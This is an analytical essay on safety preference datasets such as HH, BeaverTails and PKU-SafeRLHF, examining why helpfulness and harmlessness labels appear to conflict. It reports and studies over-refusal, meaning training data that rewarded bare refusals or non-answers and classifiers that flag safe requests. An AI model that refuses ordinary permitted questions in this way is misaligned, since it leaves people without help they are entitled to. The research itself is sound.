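Ji and colleagues generated the replies in PKU-SafeRLHF with three small models: Alpaca-7B and two successors, which they built from newer Llama models and trained on the same 52,000 general instructions. For each prompt, they sampled one reply at the default settings and ten at a higher temperature. They then filtered out garbled text and kept good replies that differed in wording. They report 32% less garbled or unclear text than in BeaverTails.

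The paper deliberately left out chat models, which developers have already trained as assistants, so that other researchers would know exactly what the models had learned from. It left out larger models because few academic groups could afford to train them. Both reasons are sensible, but the exclusions removed the models most likely to decline a request and then suggest something useful. In the paper's illustration, a user asks for the most effective poisons. The reply that begins "Sure, you can" gets the helpfulness label, and the reply "Sorry, I can't assist" gets the harmlessness label.

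The two replies in an HH pair could come from the same model or from different ones, according to Chehbouni and colleagues. In *Llama 2*, the paper on Meta's open chat model, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) generally had annotators choose between replies from two variants of the model at different temperatures. The team collected labels in weekly batches and used the latest variants each time, because a preference model can quickly become less accurate on replies unlike those it was trained on.

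In their safety data, they sorted the pairs by whether each reply was safe. The preferred reply was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. They left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because they believed that people would also prefer the safer reply. Annotators on this task were following safety guidelines, so many of the excluded choices may have been mistakes. But the rule also removes any pair in which someone really thought the unsafe reply was better, and the paper gives no count of the excluded pairs.

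*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) uses a much wider pool of replies. Six models, including Alpaca-7B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o mini, each answered every prompt, which gives 15 possible pairs. A kind of reply that only one of the six would write still appears in five of the 15 pairs. But if one model in a mixed pool writes better replies than another in every respect, both labels will go to its replies. The gap between the models then lowers the conflict rate, even though the robbery plan is as useful and as dangerous as before.

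### What the preferred replies looked like

Chehbouni and colleagues examined the replies that raters had chosen as less harmful in the HH dataset. They read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then labelled a random tenth of the 42,000 harmlessness conversations. They looked only at how the model responded to provocation in the chosen reply, and did not question the crowdworkers' idea of harm.

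| Category | What the preferred reply did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained the problem and gave advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Went along with the request or expressed a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

In one acceptable conversation, a user calls old people a burden on society, and the assistant says this sounds unfair and offers to talk about it. In an unhelpful one, a user asks for a list of perverse words, and the assistant gives a blank placeholder instead of a word. The harmful replies won because the alternative was worse. In one pair, a detective wants to frame someone for murder and is considering a homeless man. In the losing reply, the assistant suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. In the winning reply, it asks whether the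 detective has any homeless friends he could choose instead.

The researchers labelled the conversations themselves and read each one only once. When they labelled 400 of them again, the totals barely changed, from 184 to 183 unhelpful, 162 to 170 harmful, and 54 to 60 acceptable. But agreement between the two rounds was moderate, which implies that roughly three in ten conversations changed category. The overall shares are therefore more reliable than the label on any one conversation.

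The acceptable category includes both bare refusals and replies that explain or advise, so safe, informative replies made up at most 11.8% of the replies raters chose, and probably less. If raters tended to choose such replies when they were offered, these replies must have been at least as rare among the ones raters rejected.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the whole pool. Suppose raters always prefer an acceptable reply to a failed one and a failed one to a harmful one, and that the two replies are independent draws. A harmful reply then wins only if both are harmful, so if h is the harmful share of the pool and a is the acceptable share,

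$$h^2 = 0.437 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-(1-a)^2 = 0.118$$

This gives a pool of about 66% harmful replies, 6% acceptable ones and 28% failures. But two replies to the same prompt usually resemble each other, and if they always fell into the same category, the pool would have the same shares as the winning replies. The true shares are probably between these two estimates, at 44% to 66% harmful and only 6% to 12% acceptable, so raters who wanted to reward a decent refusal seldom had one to choose.

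This is good evidence that the harmlessness half of the HH dataset often rewarded failed replies, which may help explain why models trained on it claimed not to understand ordinary questions.

The problem also seems to be worse in the HH dataset than elsewhere. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a small classifier on their labels and ran it on the preferred BeaverTails replies that annotators had marked as harmless. It classified 19% of them as unhelpful. This figure is rough, because the classifier had correctly identified 79% of the unhelpful replies in a held-out part of the HH sample. They also read the 58 harmlessness examples in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and judged 62% of the preferred replies acceptable.

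### Two pools and two instructions

Whether a better pool of replies lowers the conflict rate depends on what raters take "helpful" to mean.

Suppose two projects use the same red-team prompts but different pools of replies. In both pools, 55% of the replies are detailed and unsafe, close to the share of unsafe replies in BeaverTails, and 5% are bare refusals. The other 40% are failed answers, such as "I don't understand the question", in the first pool and safe informative replies in the second. Each project forms pairs by drawing two replies independently from its pool. For simplicity, assume that all safe replies are equally harmless and that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels never conflict when both replies are of the same kind.

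If "helpful" means complying with the request, the unsafe answer is the more helpful reply in any pair with a safe one. In the first pool, it meets a failed answer or a bare refusal with probability

$$2(0.55)(0.40) + 2(0.55)(0.05) = 0.44 + 0.055 = 0.495$$

The factor of two is needed because either reply can be drawn first. All of these pairs conflict, so the conflict rate is 49.5%. In the second pool, the unsafe answer is paired with a safe informative reply in 44% of pairs and with a bare refusal in 5.5%. The rater still marks the unsafe answer as more helpful each time, so the conflict rate is again 49.5%.

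The raters might think that a safe informative reply is at least as helpful as an unsafe one, perhaps because they judge by the user's interests. The conflict in the first pool would stay the same, because that pool contains no safe informative replies. In the second pool, the 44% of pairs that compare a safe informative reply with an unsafe one would no longer conflict, and only the 5.5% with a bare refusal still would.

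| How raters judge helpfulness | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| By compliance with the request | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| A safe informative reply is at least as helpful as an unsafe one | 49.5% | 5.5% |

Improving only the pool of replies has no effect on the conflict rate, and neither does rewriting only the instructions. Someone who tested only the first change might therefore conclude that the replies on offer don't matter. But changing both lowers the rate by 44 points, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the drop belongs to each. The drop can't be due to dilution, since the unsafe share is 55% throughout.

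The second row is too optimistic for many real requests. A safe reply about eating sensibly may well be at least as helpful as a plan to eat nothing for three weeks, but debt advice is a poor substitute for a robbery plan if the robber just wants the money. If the safe reply is at least as helpful on only half of the requests, the conflict rate falls by 22 points instead of 44, to 27.5%. People who believe the conflict is real would expect some of it to remain in this way.

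The second pool has an advantage that the conflict rate doesn't measure. In the first pool, every detailed reply is unsafe, so a preference model trained on the harmlessness labels can predict them correctly with the rule "the less information, the better". In the second pool, both replies are informative in 44% of pairs, and this rule doesn't help to choose between them. The model has to learn something about which information is dangerous, even when raters judge helpfulness purely by compliance. An assistant trained on the second pool could therefore refuse fewer ordinary questions, even though the two datasets have the same conflict rate.

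### How often raters get a real choice

The assumption of independent draws is probably wrong in an important way. In the Llama 2 safety data, 35% of pairs had two unsafe replies and 18% had exactly one, so 44% of all replies were unsafe. At that rate, independent draws would pair a safe reply with an unsafe one about 49% of the time. The actual figure was 18%, though including the pairs that the team left out would raise it somewhat. Presumably some prompts led to unsafe replies from nearly every variant of the model and others led to none.

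BeaverTails may have the same pattern. Chehbouni and colleagues report that 45% of its preferred replies were harmful. Its rules rank any safe reply above any unsafe one for harmlessness, so an unsafe reply can be preferred on that measure only if both replies are unsafe. In the larger release, 55% of all replies were unsafe. If both figures are right, only about 21% of pairs offered a choice between a safe and an unsafe reply. This estimate is shaky because the 45% is close to the share of *safe* replies in the whole dataset and may have been confused with it.

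Even if the two replies in each BeaverTails pair were drawn independently, only 49% of pairs would offer a choice between a safe reply and an unsafe one. Li and colleagues found that about 54% of pairs conflict, so at least a few of the conflicts, and perhaps most, are between two safe replies or two unsafe ones, unlike the choice between a robbery plan and a refusal. Some of these pairs may differ in a way that matters, such as one unsafe answer being far more detailed than the other, but others may differ only slightly.

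Touvron and colleagues found that their reward models agreed with annotators less often when the annotators saw little difference between the replies. The annotators marked how much better the preferred reply was. On pairs marked "significantly better", the safety reward model agreed with the annotator 94.3% of the time. On pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", it agreed 55.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Between the same two categories, the helpfulness reward model's agreement on helpfulness pairs fell from 80.7% to 54.7%.

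The Llama 2 paper also reports how the helpfulness model did on the *safety* pairs. Where the annotator had marked a clear difference, the model chose the same reply as the annotator 89.9% of the time. The two models could thus have disagreed on at most 16% of these pairs. This is some evidence that a clearly safer reply in the Llama 2 pool was usually at least as helpful as the alternative. However, the helpfulness model had seen some safety data in training, so it may instead have learned to favour safe replies to dangerous prompts.

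Raters who had to pick the safer of two safe replies may have judged them on general quality instead. That would explain why the safety model got better at judging such pairs when helpfulness comparisons made up 10% of its training data. Labels chosen this way would make helpfulness and harmlessness agree more often, for reasons that have little to do with harm.

### Conflicts between replies of the same kind

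Vu and colleagues distinguish between *informative* conflicts, which reflect a real trade-off between objectives, and *uninformative* ones, which arise between replies of the same kind. They illustrate the distinction with pairs of replies from differently trained versions of the same base model. Reward models scored the replies. A positive number in the table means reply A scored higher.

| Request | Reply A | Reply B | Helpfulness, A minus B | Harmlessness, A minus B | Kind of conflict |
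|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives an address | Declines | +10.09 | −45.38 | Informative |
| Making a phishing website more sophisticated | Declines and offers help with a legitimate site | Declines | +16.87 | −6.19 | Informative |
| A senator's home address | Declines | Declines with the same closing sentence | −0.25 | +2.69 | Uninformative |
| Using emotional manipulation "safely" | Declines | Declines | +1.98 | −2.62 | Uninformative |

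All four pairs count as conflicts, because only the signs of the differences matter, not their size.

The first pair supports the view that the goals really conflict. The user wants an address, and even a kind, well-informed refusal doesn't contain one. A better pool of replies might include the senator's office number, which would serve most people who want to contact him. It wouldn't serve someone who wants to go to his house, and that person is the reason for withholding the address.

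The phishing pair is informative in Vu and colleagues' sense, because an assistant that learned to write reply A would gain much more helpfulness than it would lose in harmlessness. But the pair is much weaker evidence that the two goals are opposed, since neither reply helps with phishing and offering to help with an honest website seems harmless. A person following the BeaverTails guide, which favours safe replies that offer guidance, would probably have preferred reply A on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The conflict seems to come from the reward model giving higher harmlessness scores to stern refusals. The model also gave a negative score, on a scale where higher is safer, to a short factual answer about what the online black market Silk Road was.

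Labels for near-identical refusals conflict for a different reason. When two replies are equally harmless and equally useless, tiny differences in phrasing decide which scores higher, and they can easily favor one reply on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness. Vu and colleagues turned score differences into labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, so a small gap gives an uncertain label. For the two refusals to give the senator's address, reply A is labeled more helpful with probability 0.44 and more harmless with probability 0.94, so the two labels would conflict in about 55% of draws. For the pair in which one reply gives an address, they would conflict in practically every draw.

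A minimum gap would remove some of these cases. Requiring both differences to exceed three points, for instance, would remove the two uninformative conflicts and keep the two informative ones. But it would also keep the phishing pair, so a large gap doesn't show that a person would see a trade-off.

Drawing both replies from one well-behaved model makes the problem worse. As calculated earlier, if a model complies with a dangerous request 10% of the time, only 18% of pairs are mixed, with one reply that complies and one that declines. Suppose each label is a coin toss in the other 82%, so that half of those pairs conflict. If all of the mixed pairs conflict too, the total is 18% plus 41%, or 59%. More than two-thirds of the conflicts would then result from chance. A researcher who looked only at the total might think the goals were strongly opposed, even though the model rarely produced a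 dangerous reply.

Vu and colleagues don't report how many of their conflicts were informative. Their figure of 50% to 60% for PKU-SafeRLHF includes both kinds of conflict and comes from pairs their method selected, not from a random sample.

### Whether better comparisons make better assistants

If poor sets of candidate replies cause much of the trade-off, assistants trained on better comparisons should become both more helpful and more harmless. In the PKU-SafeRLHF paper, Ji and colleagues trained three small models on their new dataset and, for comparison, on BeaverTails, using separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels in both cases. The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version.

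| Model | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 76.8% | 87.3% | 83.7% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2-7B | 78.7% | 87.4% | 63.8% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3-8B | 74.9% | 87.8% | 77.1% | 92.5% |

The newer dataset gave better results on both criteria for every model. Besides different replies, it had more varied prompts and annotators who worked with an AI system, which may also have helped. But switching to it added less than three points of harmlessness for Alpaca-7B, which had written the replies in at least the smaller release of BeaverTails. It added 30 and 15 points for the other two models, whose replies are in PKU-SafeRLHF. This is what one would expect if labels work best on the kinds of reply a model itself produces, as Touvron and colleagues thought.

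Vu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of several methods for selecting which pairs to label. Every method had the same candidate pairs, number of labels and training procedure. With PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and the model Qwen3.5-9B, two earlier methods made the assistant more harmless but less helpful, while the new method improved both. The choice of pairs therefore affected whether a trade-off appeared. However, Vu and colleagues measured the improvement with reward models rather than human judges.

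The new method kept the pairs with genuine trade-offs, so its gains on both scores did not come from removing them. In several of the examples Vu and colleagues print, the assistant trained with this method declines the dangerous part of a request and suggests something legitimate, while the other assistants only decline.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of adding safe, informative replies. To do that, researchers could keep the BeaverTails prompts, annotators, instructions and unsafe replies, and replace only the failed answers with safe, informative ones. They could then train one assistant on the original labels and another on the new ones, and ask both assistants ordinary questions, such as how to terminate a contract, and harmful ones, such as how to rob a bank. If the original selection of replies causes over-refusal, the assistant trained on the new labels should answer more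 of the ordinary questions, while both should still withhold a plan for the robbery.

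## Whether safety is judged on the reply alone or on the whole exchange

Adding safe informative replies to the pool helps only if raters recognise them as safe. A useful reply often has to mention something unpleasant, such as an injury, a drug or a crime, and a rater who looks only at the wording may prefer a refusal that doesn't mention it. Raters can avoid this by considering whether the request and reply together put anyone at risk.

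### One reply to three people

Suppose a teacher asks an assistant how to tell whether someone at home is hurting a child in her class. One reply lists warning signs, such as unexplained bruises and a fear of going home, and tells her whom to contact. Another apologises and declines to discuss the subject.

A rater who sees only the two replies, and picks the one with less alarming content, will mark the refusal as less harmful. The list is more helpful, so the two labels conflict. A rater who also sees the teacher's question can tell that the list might protect a child and that the refusal might leave him in danger. She marks the list as both more helpful and less harmful, so her labels agree.

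If the same list goes to a father who says he hits his son and wants to know what would make a teacher suspicious, the text is unchanged, but it now helps him hide what he is doing. A third person might ask what signs of abuse teachers look for and give no reason. In all three cases, the list does more of what the person asked for.

| Who asks | Judged on the reply alone | Judged on the whole exchange |
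|---|---|---|
| The worried teacher | Refusal is less harmful, so the pair conflicts | List is less harmful, so there is no conflict |
| The violent father | Refusal is less harmful, so the pair conflicts | Refusal is less harmful, so the pair conflicts |
| Someone who gives no reason | Refusal is less harmful, so the pair conflicts | Depends on whom the rater imagines |

Raters who judge only the text of the reply favour the refusal whatever the request, so training on their labels does not teach an assistant to treat the teacher and the father differently.

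However, few of the human labels discussed so far come from people who saw only the reply. Anthropic's workers had written the requests, and Ji and colleagues told the BeaverTails annotators to consider question and answer together, so not seeing the request can't explain much of the conflict in those two datasets. Some automatic judges do score replies without the request, such as the moderation software that scores the toxicity of each utterance separately. Reward models receive the prompt, but they can still learn to score by surface features, as the harmlessness model did when it rewarded refusals to discuss yogurt.

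### The BeaverTails procedure

Ji and colleagues told annotators that a well-aimed answer can remove the risk in an unsafe question and so make the exchange safe. They call an exchange "risk-neutral" if it neither encourages harm nor leads to an unsafe outcome. Annotators checked each exchange against 14 categories:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
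- violence, incitement and helping with crime
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violations
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour
- sexually explicit content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

An exchange counted as safe only if it was risk-neutral in all 14 harm categories. When annotators later ranked the replies for harmlessness, they saw these labels and had to put every safe reply above every unsafe one. They could flag a label that looked wrong, and the research team then checked it.

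A reply can be labeled unsafe because of what it leaves out. Under the BeaverTails rules, if a user makes a prejudiced remark, annotators must mark a reply as unsafe unless it rebuts, opposes or discourages the remark. A reply that ignores the prejudice and answers the rest of the message would pass if judged on its text alone. Under these rules, it loses to a refusal on harmlessness but probably beats it on helpfulness, so the two labels favor different replies.

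### What the ranking rule does to small risks

The category of non-violent unethical behaviour includes bullying and plagiarism, but also pranks and teaching people to swear. Suppose a man learning English asks how to swear like his colleagues. One reply gives a good lesson with a few mild words, and another says "I don't understand the question". The non-answer must rank higher on harmlessness because it is safe and the lesson is unsafe. But the lesson ranks higher on helpfulness, so the two labels conflict.

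Annotators can still rank the swearing lesson above a bomb recipe, because the rule lets them rank unsafe replies against each other. But the comparison between the lesson and the non-answer doesn't record how small the risk was.

Requiring a clean result in all 14 categories also magnifies small mistakes. Suppose a detailed and harmless reply has a 1% chance of a mistaken flag in each category, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one flag is

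$$1 - 0.99^{14} \approx 0.13$$

A bare refusal contains almost nothing to flag, so it would mistakenly win on harmlessness in about 13% of pairs, even though Ji and colleagues told annotators to rank a safe reply with more guidance above a bare refusal. With a 2% chance of a mistaken flag per category, the figure is about 25%. The real numbers are probably lower for a given error rate, because the categories overlap and mistakes in them would too.

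Training can soften the rule. Ji and colleagues trained a cost model, which gives more harmful exchanges higher scores, and used the safe and unsafe labels to fix its zero point. Safe exchanges should score below zero and unsafe ones above. If R is a reply's helpfulness score and C its cost, the assistant learns to raise

$$R - \lambda C$$

The weight λ rises while the average cost is above zero and falls while it is below. Suppose the swearing lesson has R = 3 and C = 0.5, and the non-answer has R = −1 and C = −2. With λ = 1, the lesson scores higher, 2.5 to 1. With λ = 2, the non-answer scores higher, 3 to 2. A trivial flag therefore determines the harmlessness ranking but not necessarily what the assistant does. But λ is a single number for the whole training set, so if many prompts ask for help with serious crimes, it may rise far enough to discourage the swearing lesson too.

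A judge that grades severity might avoid this. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to separate borderline violations from severe ones, using stricter and looser versions of the same written rule. They then trained a small assistant under five safety policies, using either their reward model or Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, as the judge. With one training method, their reward model produced a safer and more helpful assistant under all five policies. With another, the assistant was safer but less helpful. Their reward model also followed unfamiliar policies better, so even the good results may not be due to the grading.

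### The CourtGuard audit

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, compared existing safety labels with the verdicts people reached under different rules. They built an automatic judge in which one language model argues that a reply is dangerous, another defends it and a third decides. All three work from passages from the safety policies of OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry consortium. When CourtGuard's verdict differed from a benchmark's label, three people reviewed its reasoning, and the researchers changed the label only if all three agreed with the verdict.

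They changed 22 of the 150 labels (14.67%) in their BeaverTails sample and 39 of the 270 (14.44%) in their sample from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

On BeaverTails, the results from Suleymanov and colleagues imply that practically every label change was from unsafe to safe. ShieldGemma 9B, a classifier that called nearly every reply safe, matched 18% of the original labels and 33% of the revised ones, a gain of about 22 replies. The 18% match also implies that roughly nine in ten of the sampled replies were originally labeled unsafe, which left few safe labels to change. Yet Suleymanov and colleagues say that they focused on replies CourtGuard had flagged despite the benchmark's label, which suggests changes from safe to unsafe.

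The difference between judging exchanges and judging content may not explain all 22 of these labels, because the written rules differ in other ways too. Under one version of the MLCommons rules that Suleymanov and colleagues used, the judge evaluates only the response and uses the prompt "only for context", so a reply that ignores a prejudiced remark could well count as safe. That version also has no category for teaching people to swear or for strong political opinions, and it allows general information that anyone could find with a search engine.

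CourtGuard also has a more lenient threshold than BeaverTails, which labels an exchange unsafe if it gets a single flag. CourtGuard's judge gives one score from 1 to 3 for breaking the rules and another for practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 is safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe. A reply with a moderate breach and little danger gets 2 + 1 = 3 and passes, as the swearing lesson probably would.

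Jiang and colleagues show how much a policy's rules can affect safety labels for the same exchanges. They had their model judge BeaverTails exchanges that violated a single category under different policies. It marked 84% as unsafe under a strict policy, about 72% when they deleted the relevant category, and about 14% when they replaced it with a rule permitting that kind of content. A change in the written policy could therefore explain all 22 changed labels, even if people did not switch between judging the reply and judging the exchange.

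The three reviewers also read CourtGuard's argument before deciding, which may have swayed them. Suleymanov and colleagues say that a changed label doesn't mean the original was wrong, since each benchmark defines harm differently. The audit is good evidence that safety labels depend on the rules, but it can't show how many depend on seeing the request.

### Safe requests with alarming words

The teacher's question resembles the requests in over-refusal tests. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) contrasts dangerous requests with safe ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) also tests for over-refusal.

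Both benchmarks consist only of prompts, so Jiang and colleagues had to supply the replies. Each reply was "Sure." followed by a repeat of the prompt, and they instructed the classifiers to treat going along with a harmful prompt as unsafe. Suleymanov and colleagues instead used replies from language models. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

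| Classifier | XSTest with model replies (Suleymanov and colleagues) | XSTest with "Sure." replies (Jiang and colleagues) | OR-Bench with "Sure." replies (Jiang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The same classifier can get very different scores. GPT-OSS-Safeguard did very well on XSTest and poorly on OR-Bench, so a classifier that handles one set of alarming words well may not handle another. The gap between the two XSTest columns is harder to interpret because the studies also used different instructions and different shares of unsafe items. ShieldGemma's 0.15 looks especially odd, since a smaller version scored 0.62 in the same test.

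The "Sure." replies contain no information, so a classifier's score for them can depend only on the request. That score doesn't measure whether the classifier would accept a frank list of the signs of abuse.

Suleymanov and colleagues also tested xGuard, a classifier given only the prompt. On XSTest, it flagged 96% of the unsafe replies, but its accuracy was 67%, which implies it also wrongly flagged roughly 39% of the safe ones. WildGuard, which was given both prompt and reply, flagged all the unsafe replies and about 4% of the safe ones. The comparison is loose because these are different models. Still, a judge given only the father's question has no way to detect whether the assistant declined to help him, so it will tend to label a good refusal as a dangerous exchange.

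Every classifier had the same XSTest scores before and after the audit, so the audit apparently did not change the XSTest labels. People seem to find these cases fairly clear. Chehbouni and colleagues found that a model refused the same safe question far more often for some ethnic groups than for others, which is also hard to explain as a difficult judgement about risk.

### Whether raters agree less about exchanges

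One argument for judging the reply alone is that labels should be more repeatable, because raters wouldn't have to guess who is asking. For example, when someone asks about signs of abuse and gives no reason, one rater may imagine a teacher and another a violent father, so they choose different replies even though they have the same values.

The available agreement figures support this only weakly. In the larger BeaverTails release, annotators agreed on whether an exchange was safe 81.7% of the time. Two people guessing at random in the same proportions would agree about 51% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators therefore score roughly 0.63. Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label replies to nine kinds of prompt, mostly attempts to get around a model's safety training, under the MLCommons policy. They report an average of 0.79 on a similar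 scale, but for two of the nine kinds, every reply had the same label, which they counted as perfect agreement. Without those two, the average is 0.72.

The gap between 0.63 and 0.72 is in the direction expected under this argument, but it is small, and the two projects had different replies, categories and annotators. Annotators using the MLCommons policy could consult the prompt as context, so neither figure measures judgement of the reply alone.

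Better support comes from one of the nine sets, which used an attack called Puzzler. The attack hides a harmful request behind indirect clues, so a rater has to work out what the user wants before judging whether the reply provides it. Agreement was 0.48, the lowest of any set, and all three raters gave the same label only 64% of the time. The set has only 100 examples, so this isn't conclusive, but it fits the idea that raters disagree more when they have to guess the user's purpose.

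The early problems with BeaverTails had different causes. Ji and colleagues say the worst disagreements were about whether an incorrect reply counts as harmful and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalisation. Hiding the question wouldn't have settled either dispute, because both were about what counts as harm.

Raters also agreed much less about rankings than about labels. Two BeaverTails annotators chose the same reply as less harmful 60.9% of the time and the same reply as more helpful 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. The ranking rule should produce agreement whenever one reply is safe and the other isn't, if both annotators use the same safety labels. If 22% of pairs were like that and annotators chose at random for the rest, they would agree 61% of the time. That 22% is close to the earlier rough estimate that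 21% of BeaverTails pairs offered a choice between a safe and an unsafe reply. Annotators may therefore have agreed little more often than chance about which of two safe replies, or two unsafe ones, was less harmful.

Developers can reduce the guesswork without hiding the request. The MLCommons rules tell judges to assume that an ambiguous request is benign unless it might involve the sexual exploitation of children. With that default, raters should all accept the list of warning signs when the person asking gives no reason. They would agree more often, though some people who ask that question will be like the father.

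Researchers could test this directly by showing raters the same replies without the prompts and then, some weeks later, with them. A second group would need to see the prompts both times, to measure how many choices change even when the prompts are always visible. If judging the reply alone creates conflict on safe requests, raters in the first group should switch from the refusal to the list when they see the teacher's question, but stay with the refusal when they see the father's.

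## How much of the disagreement is rater noise

Raters disagree even when the task stays the same. They misread replies, get tired, or have to pick one of two replies when they see no difference between them. A single mistake can produce conflicting labels. For example, when a user asks how to store leftover rice, any sensible rater should prefer storage advice to a refusal on both criteria. If she clicks the wrong reply for one criterion, her labels conflict even though she saw no tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness.

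### What the agreement figures measure

Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what makes a good reply rather than from carelessness.

In the larger BeaverTails release, Ji and colleagues found that two crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, 62.39% of helpfulness choices and 60.91% of harmlessness choices.

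Agreement on the rankings is surprisingly low given the project's quality control. The research team sampled at least 10% of the data it received and accepted a batch only if the team agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. If two workers each match the researchers 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they match each other with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. That is almost exactly the rate for the safety labels but far above the rate for the rankings. Perhaps the 90% standard applied mainly to the safety labels, or the researchers accepted any ranking they found defensible.

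### What noise alone would produce

Suppose that every pair has a correct answer on each criterion, and that a rater misses it with probability e, independently of everyone else. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad 1-2e = \sqrt{2a-1}$$

The BeaverTails figures give an error rate of about 25% for helpfulness and 27% for harmlessness. The HH figure also gives about 25%, assuming researchers and crowdworkers made mistakes equally often. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%.

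Now suppose that the true preferences never conflict. A rater's two labels then conflict whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

$$f = 0.251 \times 0.734 + 0.749 \times 0.266 \approx 0.38$$

So noise alone would make 38% of pairs labelled by a single rater conflict. (The figure would be 32% with the slightly higher agreement that *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports for separate labels.) If the true preferences always conflicted, a mistake on just one of the two labels would hide the conflict, so only 62% of pairs would show it.

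More generally, if c is the true conflict rate and o is the recorded one,

$$o = f(1-c) + (1-f)c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{o-f}{1-2f}$$

| True conflict rate | Recorded conflict rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 100% | 62% |

Independent noise pulls every rate towards 50%, so it exaggerates conflict only when the true rate is below half. Li and colleagues found a rate of 53.83% in BeaverTails, which the formula corrects to (0.5383 − 0.3837)/0.2325, or about 66%. On these assumptions, careless raters made helpfulness and harmlessness look less opposed than they were.

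The correction also magnifies small errors, because it divides by 0.2325. If the conflict rate comes from the subset of about 10,000 pairs that Li and colleagues used in their experiments, a sampling error of one percentage point becomes about four points after correction.

PKU-SafeRLHF has no comparable figure. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) found 3,552 pairs in which the more helpful reply was not the safer one and the two replies differed in the severity of their harm. This count leaves out conflicts between replies whose harm was equally severe, so it can't serve as a conflict rate.

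Noise could help explain why reward models disagree more than human labels do. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model ordered BeaverTails replies differently 74% of the time. A reward model learns from many labels, so individual rating errors should partly cancel out. If the true rate of disagreement were 74%, raters this noisy would record about 56%, which is close to the 54% in the human labels.

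The match may well be a coincidence, because both models were small and were trained on the two halves of the HH dataset. Their disagreement on BeaverTails could therefore result from separate collection. It can't show what a model would learn from joint labels, so it is not good evidence against the idea that separate collection causes the conflict.

### Two labels from one person

In BeaverTails, the same annotator gave both the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings, so her mistakes may be linked. For example, she might rank a reply first on both criteria because she likes its friendly tone. If the other reply was better on both, she makes two mistakes but records no conflict. If the friendly reply was more helpful but also more harmful, her rankings miss a real conflict.

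Conversely, an annotator who expects useful replies to be dangerous may rank a reply first for helpfulness and then, without much thought, last for harmlessness. She would record conflicts on ordinary pairs as well as on dangerous ones.

These habits can't be told apart from the agreement figures, which compare people on one criterion at a time. If the error rates stay at 25% and 27% but the mistakes can be linked in any way, a recorded conflict rate of 53.83% is consistent with any true rate from about 4% to 100%. The true rate could be near 4% only if annotators' mistakes nearly always turned agreement between the two labels into conflict, which is hard to believe. A milder form of the habit is plausible, though, since the BeaverTails guide used a crime plan to illustrate helpfulness.

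Some datasets have conflict rates far below 38%. Li and colleagues found conflicts between any two of three objectives in only 11.86% of HelpSteer pairs. If HelpSteer's raters had made independent mistakes on a quarter of their labels, 56% of pairs would have shown a conflict even if there were no real ones. The raters must have made fewer mistakes, or made them on several criteria at once.

Researchers could check for linked mistakes by taking the helpfulness label from one annotator and the harmlessness label from another. If the conflict rate fell, this would suggest that individual annotators' expectations were creating conflicts.

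### Where the mistakes fall

The formula treats every pair as equally hard, which is surely wrong. The BeaverTails ranking rule should make annotators agree on the harmlessness of a mixed pair even if the safety label they were shown is wrong. The formula gives an error rate of about 10% for the safety labels themselves, so both labels in a pair would be right only about 81% of the time.

Annotators seem to have done better on clear cases in PKU-SafeRLHF. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to judge the safety of the replies in 43,452 pairs. The model rated the preferred reply safe and the rejected one unsafe in 16.0% of pairs, and the paper's other percentages imply that the reverse happened in only about 0.3%. So when exactly one reply was safe, the annotators chose it about 98% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because the annotators worked with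 an AI system that could make the same mistakes as GPT-4o mini.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also counts some correct labels as noise. GPT-4o mini judged the preferred reply unsafe in 82.2% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, but a rater who has to choose between two unsafe replies can correctly pick the safer one. In an example from the HH dataset, a refusal to give out a senator's home address lost its comparison. The paper explains that the refusal was less helpful, not less safe, so the rater may have correctly answered the question she was asked. Another example looks more like a real mistake, because the reply marked as safer helps with an illegal request and the other doesn't.

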